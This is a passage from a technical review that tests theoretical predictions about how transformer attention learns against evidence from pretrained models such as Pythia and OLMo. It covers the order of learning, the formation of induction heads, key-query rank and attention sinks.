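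These high pseudo-ranks are compatible with the low stable ranks that Boix-Adserà and colleagues found. A matrix with one singular value of 10 and 127 of 1 has a pseudo-rank of 0.95 but a stable rank of only 2.3. Boix-Adserà and colleagues also measured the change in the weights, and trained without decay. With decay, that measure becomes misleading because whatever decay removes from the random initial matrix appears in the change with its sign reversed. The change can therefore gain rank while the trained matrix loses it.

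### Which predictions survive

Few experiments change only one of these conditions, so some entries below rest on calculations or on a single small model.

| Prediction | Larger starting weights | Adam and other optimisers | Weight decay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Values learn before attention scores | Less visible: Li, Li and Risteski did not usually see separate stages at default settings | Survives sign descent in the two-token model | No direct test |
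| Attention narrows without end | Narrowing occurred in Tian and colleagues' ordinary transformers, but its order can depend on the starting scores | Narrowing survives Adam in Syn-Small, but the favoured tokens change | Fails in the two-token calculation, where narrowing stops at a finite gap |
| The loss has several plateaus | Fails at large scales in linear attention, as Zhang and colleagues found | Varre and colleagues saw plateaus with Adam, but simplified Muon removes them in linear attention | Longer waits and fewer learned directions, by calculation |
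| Key-query rank grows in steps | Less distinct in the vision transformer of Boix-Adserà and colleagues | Visible with Adam in one head's eigenvalues, but gradual in layer averages | Not tested, because those runs had no decay |
| Key-query matrices change by a low-rank amount | Weaker in the same vision transformer | Survives Adam in vision transformers and GPT-2 | Not tested, but decay lowers the trained matrix's own rank, only slightly at 0.1 in the models of Han and colleagues |
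| Heads share a pattern, then separate | No sweep of overall scale, but Yüksel and colleagues found that smaller differences between heads delay separation | Survives Adam in Varre and colleagues' two-layer model | Not needed: stages also appeared without it in Yüksel and colleagues' runs |

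## Which predictions hold for heads in large language models

Pretraining a large language model breaks most of the theorems' conditions at once. It uses larger starting weights, Adam, weight decay and real text, and it trains feed-forward layers alongside attention. A prediction carries over only if its signature appears in the trained model, the mechanism behind it can operate there, and other causes of the same signature are unlikely. A fall in attention entropy, for example, would fit scan and snap, but also max-margin selection or a head that attends to the first token of every text. Most studies of pretrained models establish only the signature.

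Many of these studies use the Pythia models, which have 14 million to 12 billion parameters. Each model has 154 public checkpoints: one at the start, one at every power of two up to step 512, and one every 1,000 steps up to step 143,000. Each step covers about 2.1 million tokens, so the full training run covers 300 billion. Some studies also use OLMo models, which were trained on at least ten times as much text but have no public checkpoints from the earliest steps.

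| Prediction | Models measured | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Models learn stronger statistics first | Pythia 1B | Supported for frequent next words; order by input variance untested |
| Heads overlap before they specialise | Pythia 1.4B | Supported as a description; mechanism untested |
| Heads form in sudden stages | Pythia 14M to 410M | Supported in altered form: single abilities jump, but the total loss falls smoothly |
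| Formation time follows from the data | 35 models, 50M to 6.9B | Supported in altered form: a fitted formula works, but the derived effect of context length does not carry over |
| Key-query changes start at low rank and grow | None directly | Untested |
| Attention moves to distinctive tokens and freezes | Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B, OLMoE | Contradicted for heads that attend to the first token; untested for the rest |

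### Frequent next words come before words from the context

Chen, Bruna and Bietti (2024), in *Distributional Associations vs In-Context Reasoning*, study which of two kinds of prediction a transformer learns first. After "John gave a book to", the word "the" is a likely continuation whatever came earlier, because "the" often follows "to". They call this kind of prediction a distributional association. "Mary" is likely only if the context mentions a Mary, and they call predictions of this kind in-context reasoning.

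In one synthetic task, a fixed generic token follows a trigger half of the time. Otherwise the next token is specific to the sequence, and the model has to find it in the context. A two-layer transformer learned to predict the generic token within a few steps and formed an induction head later. The model stored the generic token in its second feed-forward layer. Without that layer, it gave the sequence-specific token a probability of about 0.98.

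To explain the order, Chen and colleagues analysed the first gradient step of a simpler model, in which one attention head and one linear feed-forward layer start at zero and their outputs are added. At equal learning rates, the feed-forward layer's prediction moves about $N$ times as far towards the generic token as the attention layer's, where $N$ is the number of ordinary tokens. This is because the feed-forward layer receives the trigger directly, whereas the value matrix receives an average of the whole context. The attention layer's signal is also noisier, and becomes reliable only after on the order of $N$ training sequences. The key-query matrix has no gradient at this step.

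Pythia 1B learned in the same order. On 100 sentences in which the right answer was one of two names, the model predicted "the" from about step 10 to step 1,000. The correct name began to rise in the model's predictions after step 500, and after about step 2,000 the model preferred it to both "the" and the other name. With the prompt "Madrid is located in", the model also learned "the" long before "Spain".

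Chen and colleagues then replaced some feed-forward matrices with low-rank approximations. At step 14,000 this raised the probability of the correct name from 2.3 to 12.3 times that of "the", which supports the idea that feed-forward layers hold the association. However, the roles of attention and feed-forward layers are not fully separate. On a benchmark of school mathematics problems, the same kind of replacement raised the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B from 44.7 to 46.1 per cent with one worked example in the prompt, but lowered it from 56.0 to 53.8 per cent with eight.

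These tests do not show whether a pattern is learned early because its signal is strong or because it is simple to compute. "The" is more frequent than any name, but predicting it also takes only the last token, while choosing the name takes several cooperating heads. The theory of linear attention predicts more narrowly that directions of high input variance are learned first. No published study appears to have tested this on a pretrained model.

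### What the first gradient steps write into attention

Im, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Transformers Learn to Associate Tokens*, derive the same order for the earliest steps of training on natural text. Their model has no feed-forward layers, but it can have any fixed depth and keeps the residual connections, the causal mask and position information. All layers train together by gradient descent from zero or very small weights. Each layer is simplified to one head with a merged key-query matrix and has one coordinate for every word in the vocabulary.

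Let $R$ be the matrix that turns the final vectors into predictions, $V$ a layer's value matrix and $W$ its key-query matrix. After $s$ steps with learning rate $\eta$, the leading terms for large $s$ are

$$R \approx s\eta\,B, \qquad V \approx \tfrac{1}{2}(s\eta)^2\,\Phi^\top B^\top, \qquad W \approx \tfrac{1}{8}(s\eta)^4\,Q$$

The three matrices on the right come from counts in the training text. $B$ records which token directly follows which, and $\Phi$ records which tokens tend to appear anywhere earlier in the context. $Q$ combines the two to measure how well one token predicts what comes after another. When $s\eta = 0.1$, the three factors are 0.1, 0.005 and 0.0000125, so the readout moves first, then the values, then the attention scores, although all the matrices have the same learning rate.

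The matrix $Q$ raises the scores of tokens that improve the prediction under the current value and readout matrices. This resembles the preference for distinct tokens that Scan and Snap describes, but here the preference is a matter of degree.

Im and colleagues trained a three-layer model of this type on TinyStories with a 3,000-word vocabulary. At a learning rate of 0.005, the cosine similarity between the learned and predicted matrices never fell below 0.998 in 100 epochs. At 0.05, it was still above 0.7 after 100 epochs, by which time the loss had fallen from 8.00 to 5.35. For this depth and sequence length, the theorem's guarantee covers only about five steps at the lower rate and less than one at the higher. The predicted associations also made sense: $B$ linked "red" with "truck", and $\Phi$ linked "fish" with "pond".

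They then examined Pythia 1.4B, whose weights cannot be compared directly with the prediction because the model has feed-forward layers and multiple heads. For each layer they averaged the heads' key-query matrices, used the average to score pairs of tokens, and compared the correlations among those scores with the correlations that $Q$ implies. Early in training, the two sets of correlations agreed strongly in every layer except the first. Later the weights diverged from the prediction, starting in the lower layers.

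Part of the agreement may come from token frequency, which affects all the predicted matrices. Im and colleagues scale each row of these matrices to length 1, which removes the frequency of that row's token but not the frequencies of the tokens it is compared with. Comparing the results with those for a matrix built from frequencies alone would show how much the associations add to the agreement.

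### Heads that start alike and later change roles

The theorem gives every layer the same leading terms, so the layers should begin with the same features and differ only later. Im and colleagues looked for a similar pattern among individual heads in layers 2, 13 and 24 of Pythia 1.4B. The heads in layer 13 began to differ from one another soonest, while those in layer 2 took longer to acquire the predicted features.

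This fits the prediction that heads overlap before they specialise, but nearly every theory that assumes small initial weights predicts this overlap. The model of Yüksel and colleagues makes the more specific prediction that when one head leaves the shared pattern, the value-output matrices of the other heads take on a negative copy of what that head is learning. No one appears to have looked for this compensation in a pretrained language model.

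Specialisation in real models is also less permanent than in the theory. In *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, Xu (2026) followed individual heads through ten checkpoints each of Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE, which uses about 1 billion of its 7 billion parameters for each token. Xu counted a head as an induction head if it attended to the token after an earlier copy of the current token at least 50 times as strongly as to a typical other token.

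About two thirds of the final induction heads already met this standard after 0.3 to 2 per cent of training. But of all the heads that met it early or at the end, only about a third met it at both points. Both figures can hold if the early set is larger. For example, if 15 heads met the standard early, nine met it at the end, and six met it both times, the shared heads would be two thirds of the final set but only a third of the 18 heads in total.

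Some of the heads that stopped meeting the standard became attention sinks, which put much of their weight on the first token whatever it is. Removing these heads no longer harmed the model's ability to continue repeated sequences. Others began attending to the earlier copy itself instead of the token after it. These still mattered, because finding the earlier copy is part of the same computation. In the theory of Yüksel and colleagues, a head that leaves the shared pattern settles permanently on its new position, but in these models a head's role at one checkpoint is a poor guide to its role at the end of training.

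### Sudden abilities and a smooth loss

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* provided much of the support for the idea that heads form in stages. It linked the appearance of induction heads to a visible bump in the loss curve early in training. After that bump, a large model's loss falls smoothly, so any later stages must be hidden in the average loss.

*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* found clear jumps in single abilities. It tested Pythia models with 14 to 410 million parameters, using ten random seeds per size. When the task was to continue a repeated sequence, the probability of the right token stayed very low and then rose sharply between two neighbouring checkpoints. The timing differed from seed to seed. Some of the smaller models never learned the task, but all ten models succeeded at both 160 million and 410 million parameters. Pattern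 completion and the choice between two names showed the same behaviour. However, most neighbouring checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart, so a change spread over several hundred steps would also look like a jump.

In the same paper, the researchers then tested whether attention caused the jump. They took the last checkpoint before the jump and gave up to 16 of its heads the attention patterns that those heads produced just after the jump, leaving all the weights unchanged. This recovered most of the improvement. Few other experiments on pretrained models change the proposed cause directly. However, the researchers chose the heads with the largest effect on the right token, which makes a strong result more likely.

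The result also supports the idea that values are learned before attention scores, because the earlier checkpoint's values must already have been good enough to work with the later patterns. It doesn't show how long the delay was, since the values could have reached that point only shortly before the checkpoint.

The local learning coefficient can reveal stages of training that are not visible in the loss. It measures how broad the low-loss region around the current weights is, and researchers estimate it from the average rise in loss at nearby weights. A narrow region gives a high coefficient, which usually means that the model depends on more structure. Peaks and troughs in the coefficient during training mark the boundaries between stages.

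In a two-layer attention-only language model with 3 million parameters, this method divides training into five stages:

1. The model learns which token tends to follow which.
2. It learns longer common phrases and starts to use position.
3. Previous-token heads begin to form in the first layer.
4. Induction heads form in the second layer.
5. The model converges.

Separate measurements of the model's behaviour and attention support these boundaries, but the stages are not the saddle-to-saddle jumps of the simplified theories. The loss has no series of plateaus, and the gradient never comes close to zero. The coefficient's derivation assumes a point where the gradient is zero, so here the coefficient serves as an empirical marker. One suggestion is that the model is near such a point for only part of the data. Unexpectedly, the coefficient falls in the third stage, although the model is gaining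 structure.

Previous-token heads come first in this sequence, but in Muşat and colleagues' theory the previous-token score grows last. The two orders may be compatible. Researchers detect an induction head by its attention to the right token, which requires a working previous-token head, so this measure can't rise before that head forms, even if the second layer's weights grow first. Previous-token heads are also useful on their own in real text, where knowing the last two tokens helps to predict common phrases, but not in the synthetic recall task.

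### When induction heads form

*Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* gives a formula for the start of this process. It draws on 35 models, of which 29 are GPT-2 models with 50 to 350 million parameters, trained for the purpose on a billion tokens of web text, and six are Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion. The start is the point where the best head's attention to the right token begins its steep rise. For batches of $B$ sequences with $C$ tokens each, it comes after about

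$$U \approx \frac{e^{13.26}}{B^{0.37}\,C^{0.62}}$$

updates. With Pythia's batches of 1,024 sequences and 2,048 tokens per sequence, the formula gives about 390 updates, or 0.8 billion tokens. Doubling the batch size lowers the number of updates by 23 per cent but raises the number of tokens by 55 per cent. Doubling the context length lowers the updates by 35 per cent and raises the tokens by 30 per cent.

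Predicted and observed token counts have a correlation of 0.986, but this overstates the formula's accuracy because the number of tokens is the number of updates multiplied by $B$ and $C$, which are known in advance and vary enormously between runs. The formula still predicts the number of updates well, explaining 77 to 93 per cent of the variance in models left out of the fit. In six configurations that the researchers repeated with three seeds, the starting point typically varied by 2 to 16 per cent.

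The theories mispredict the effect of context length in these runs. In the recall task of Muşat and colleagues, doubling the number of pairs in the context roughly quadruples the training time, while in pretraining a longer context reduces the number of updates needed. A longer context makes the right token harder to find, but in real text it also supplies more tokens per update and more repeated pairs of words. The paper argues that these benefits outweigh the harder search, up to a point. The trend may reverse in some of its runs with very long contexts, which would limit the range over which the formula holds.

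The effect of repetition only partly matches the theory. Zucchet and colleagues found that repetition shortens the plateau. In the pretraining runs, text with more repeated pairs produced stronger induction heads, but the heads did not start forming significantly earlier. The correlation between repetition and start time was −0.64, in the direction the theory predicts, so a larger experiment might find an effect.

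Repetition affects whether induction heads form. The researchers trained 60 small models on artificial text that imitated the word-pair statistics of English. They separately varied the two parts of burstiness, which are how often tokens repeat and how often a repeated token is followed by the same token as before. According to the fitted boundary, when 10 per cent of tokens were repeats, the following token had to match about 37 per cent of the time for induction heads to form, but when 90 per cent were repeats, 16 per cent was enough.

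Model size had no detectable effect on when heads began to match repeated tokens, but *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly* found that larger models acquired abilities earlier on average. The studies measure different events. A head can start matching tokens long before the whole model answers a particular prompt correctly, because the correct answer may require several other heads. Only the study that found a size effect included the smallest Pythia models, with 14 and 31 million parameters.

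The formula differs from Xu's dates in a similar way. OLMo 1B processes about 2 million tokens per step, so the formula implies a start below 1 billion tokens. Xu, who also sampled checkpoints at 2 and 10 billion, dates the formation of the model's induction heads to 23 billion. Xu's high threshold probably explains much of the gap, because a head meets it only once it is strong, well after it starts to grow. Anyone proposing a theory of formation time therefore has to specify whether it predicts when a head starts to grow or when it becomes strong.

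### Key-query spectra over training

The prediction about rank applies to the change in each head's key-query matrix since the start of training. Boix-Adserà and colleagues found that the stable rank of this change rose gradually in GPT-2. Several studies come close to testing this in a larger language model, but no one appears to have tracked the change head by head across such a model's checkpoints.

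*A Controlled Study of Attention-Only Transformers* found that the rank of whole query and key matrices settled early in training in all its models, which had up to 87 million parameters, with or without feed-forward layers. The optimiser determined the level at which the rank settled, with Muon keeping the singular values two to three times as even as AdamW did. The saved checkpoints were a quarter of training apart, too far to show whether the early change came in steps.

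*The Stability of Singular Distribution* (2026) compared weight matrices in GPT-2 and LLaMA models during training with their final versions. The relative sizes of the singular values soon matched the final ones almost perfectly by cosine similarity, while the weights were still far from their final values. This measure is lenient, because any two lists of positive numbers in descending order look similar by cosine. For example, a flat spectrum and one that falls in a straight line to zero have a similarity of 0.87.

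Mainali and Teixeira, who found dips in effective rank around the time in-context learning appeared, also examined the matrices' directions in the same attention-only models. The directions stabilised early, often before in-context learning appeared, while their strengths continued to change. This would fit a process that finds directions first and strengthens them later. However, they averaged the result over key-query and value-output matrices, so it does not show that key-query matrices gain directions one at a time.

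*From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) tracked singular values during the training of Pythia models with 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters. The singular values grew unequally and later shrank. But the comparison across model sizes uses a feed-forward layer, so it provides no evidence about attention scores.

Pythia's checkpoints would allow a direct test, but they are too far apart to show the formation of induction heads in detail. If the heads start to form near step 390, the nearest checkpoints are at steps 256, 512 and 1,000. Several directions could appear between two checkpoints and look like gradual growth. A convincing test would need a new training run with checkpoints every few steps.

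### Attention sinks

Scan and snap predicts that attention moves towards distinctive tokens and then almost stops changing. Attention sinks are the hardest case for this theory. Many texts begin with the same special marker. Because the marker occurs with every possible next token, it is a common token in the theory's sense and should lose attention. If the text begins with an ordinary word instead, the theory gives no reason for attention to favour it, since the model in *Scan and Snap* ignores token order. Yet at the end of training, between 52 and 81 per cent of all heads in Xu's three models attended to the first token at least 30 times as strongly as to a typical other token.

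| Model | Tokens seen | Heads that act as sinks |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B (128 heads) | 1.1 billion | 0 |
| | 6.3 billion | 14 |
| | 21 billion | 38 |
| | 300 billion | 74 |
| OLMo 1B (256 heads) | 52 billion | 0 |
| | 117 billion | 19 |
| | 264 billion | 180 |
| | 3,048 billion | 207 |

Xu describes the change in OLMo 1B as a sharp transition, but it may have been gradual, because the checkpoints on either side of it are 147 billion tokens apart, about half of Pythia's entire training. The late date is more informative. Half of OLMo's heads had become sinks by 264 billion tokens, more than ten times the token count at which Xu dates its induction heads. In OLMoE, half the heads had become sinks by 419 billion tokens, and Xu dates the induction heads to 20 billion. That is the earliest public checkpoint, so the induction heads may have formed even earlier.

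Attention patterns therefore did not freeze when the first useful heads formed. A weaker version of the claim may hold, because OLMo gained only 27 more sink heads after the first 9 per cent of training, but individual heads can change roles while the total stays steady.

None of the proposed causes of sinks depends on distinctiveness. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) proposes the causal mask as a cause. Every later position can attend to the first token, while the first token can attend only to itself, which makes it a stable anchor. *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* (2026) found that in Llama-2-7B, the length of the first token's vector jumps at about layer 2, where attention to that token also rises. This suggests a link but does not show which change causes the other. The result is consistent with Xu's finding that the two lowest layers of all three models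 contained no sink heads at any checkpoint.

*Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (2026) compares the training of two versions of a 410-million-parameter model with Pythia's architecture. In the ordinary version, attention to the first token rose sharply in the middle and later layers. The other version had a gate that could scale the output of attention up or down, and its attention to the first token stayed much lower throughout training.

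Sinks probably form because a softmax head cannot attend to nothing, and attending to a sink lets it contribute almost nothing. A gate can reduce the head's output without a sink.

The basic score gradient can produce this behaviour even though scan and snap does not. Suppose a head spreads its attention evenly over three tokens. The first passes on nothing, so more weight on it would leave the loss unchanged ($b = 0$), while more weight on either of the others would raise the loss ($b = 0.3$). The average of $b$ is 0.2, so the derivative of the loss with respect to the first token's score is $\frac{1}{3}(0-0.2) \approx -0.07$. Gradient descent therefore raises that score, although the token carries no information about what comes next.

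Scan and Snap excludes the case of a head that contributes nothing, because its model has no residual connection. The head is the only source of information for the prediction, so contributing nothing never lowers the loss. In a real transformer, the residual connection and dozens of other heads also supply information, and a head may lower the loss by adding little or nothing to the output.

For heads that are not sinks, the early agreement between Pythia 1.4B and the matrix $Q$ suggests that predictive tokens do gain score at first. A full test would rank the tokens each head attends to by how well they identify the next token, then track that ranking across checkpoints. No published study of a large language model appears to have done this.
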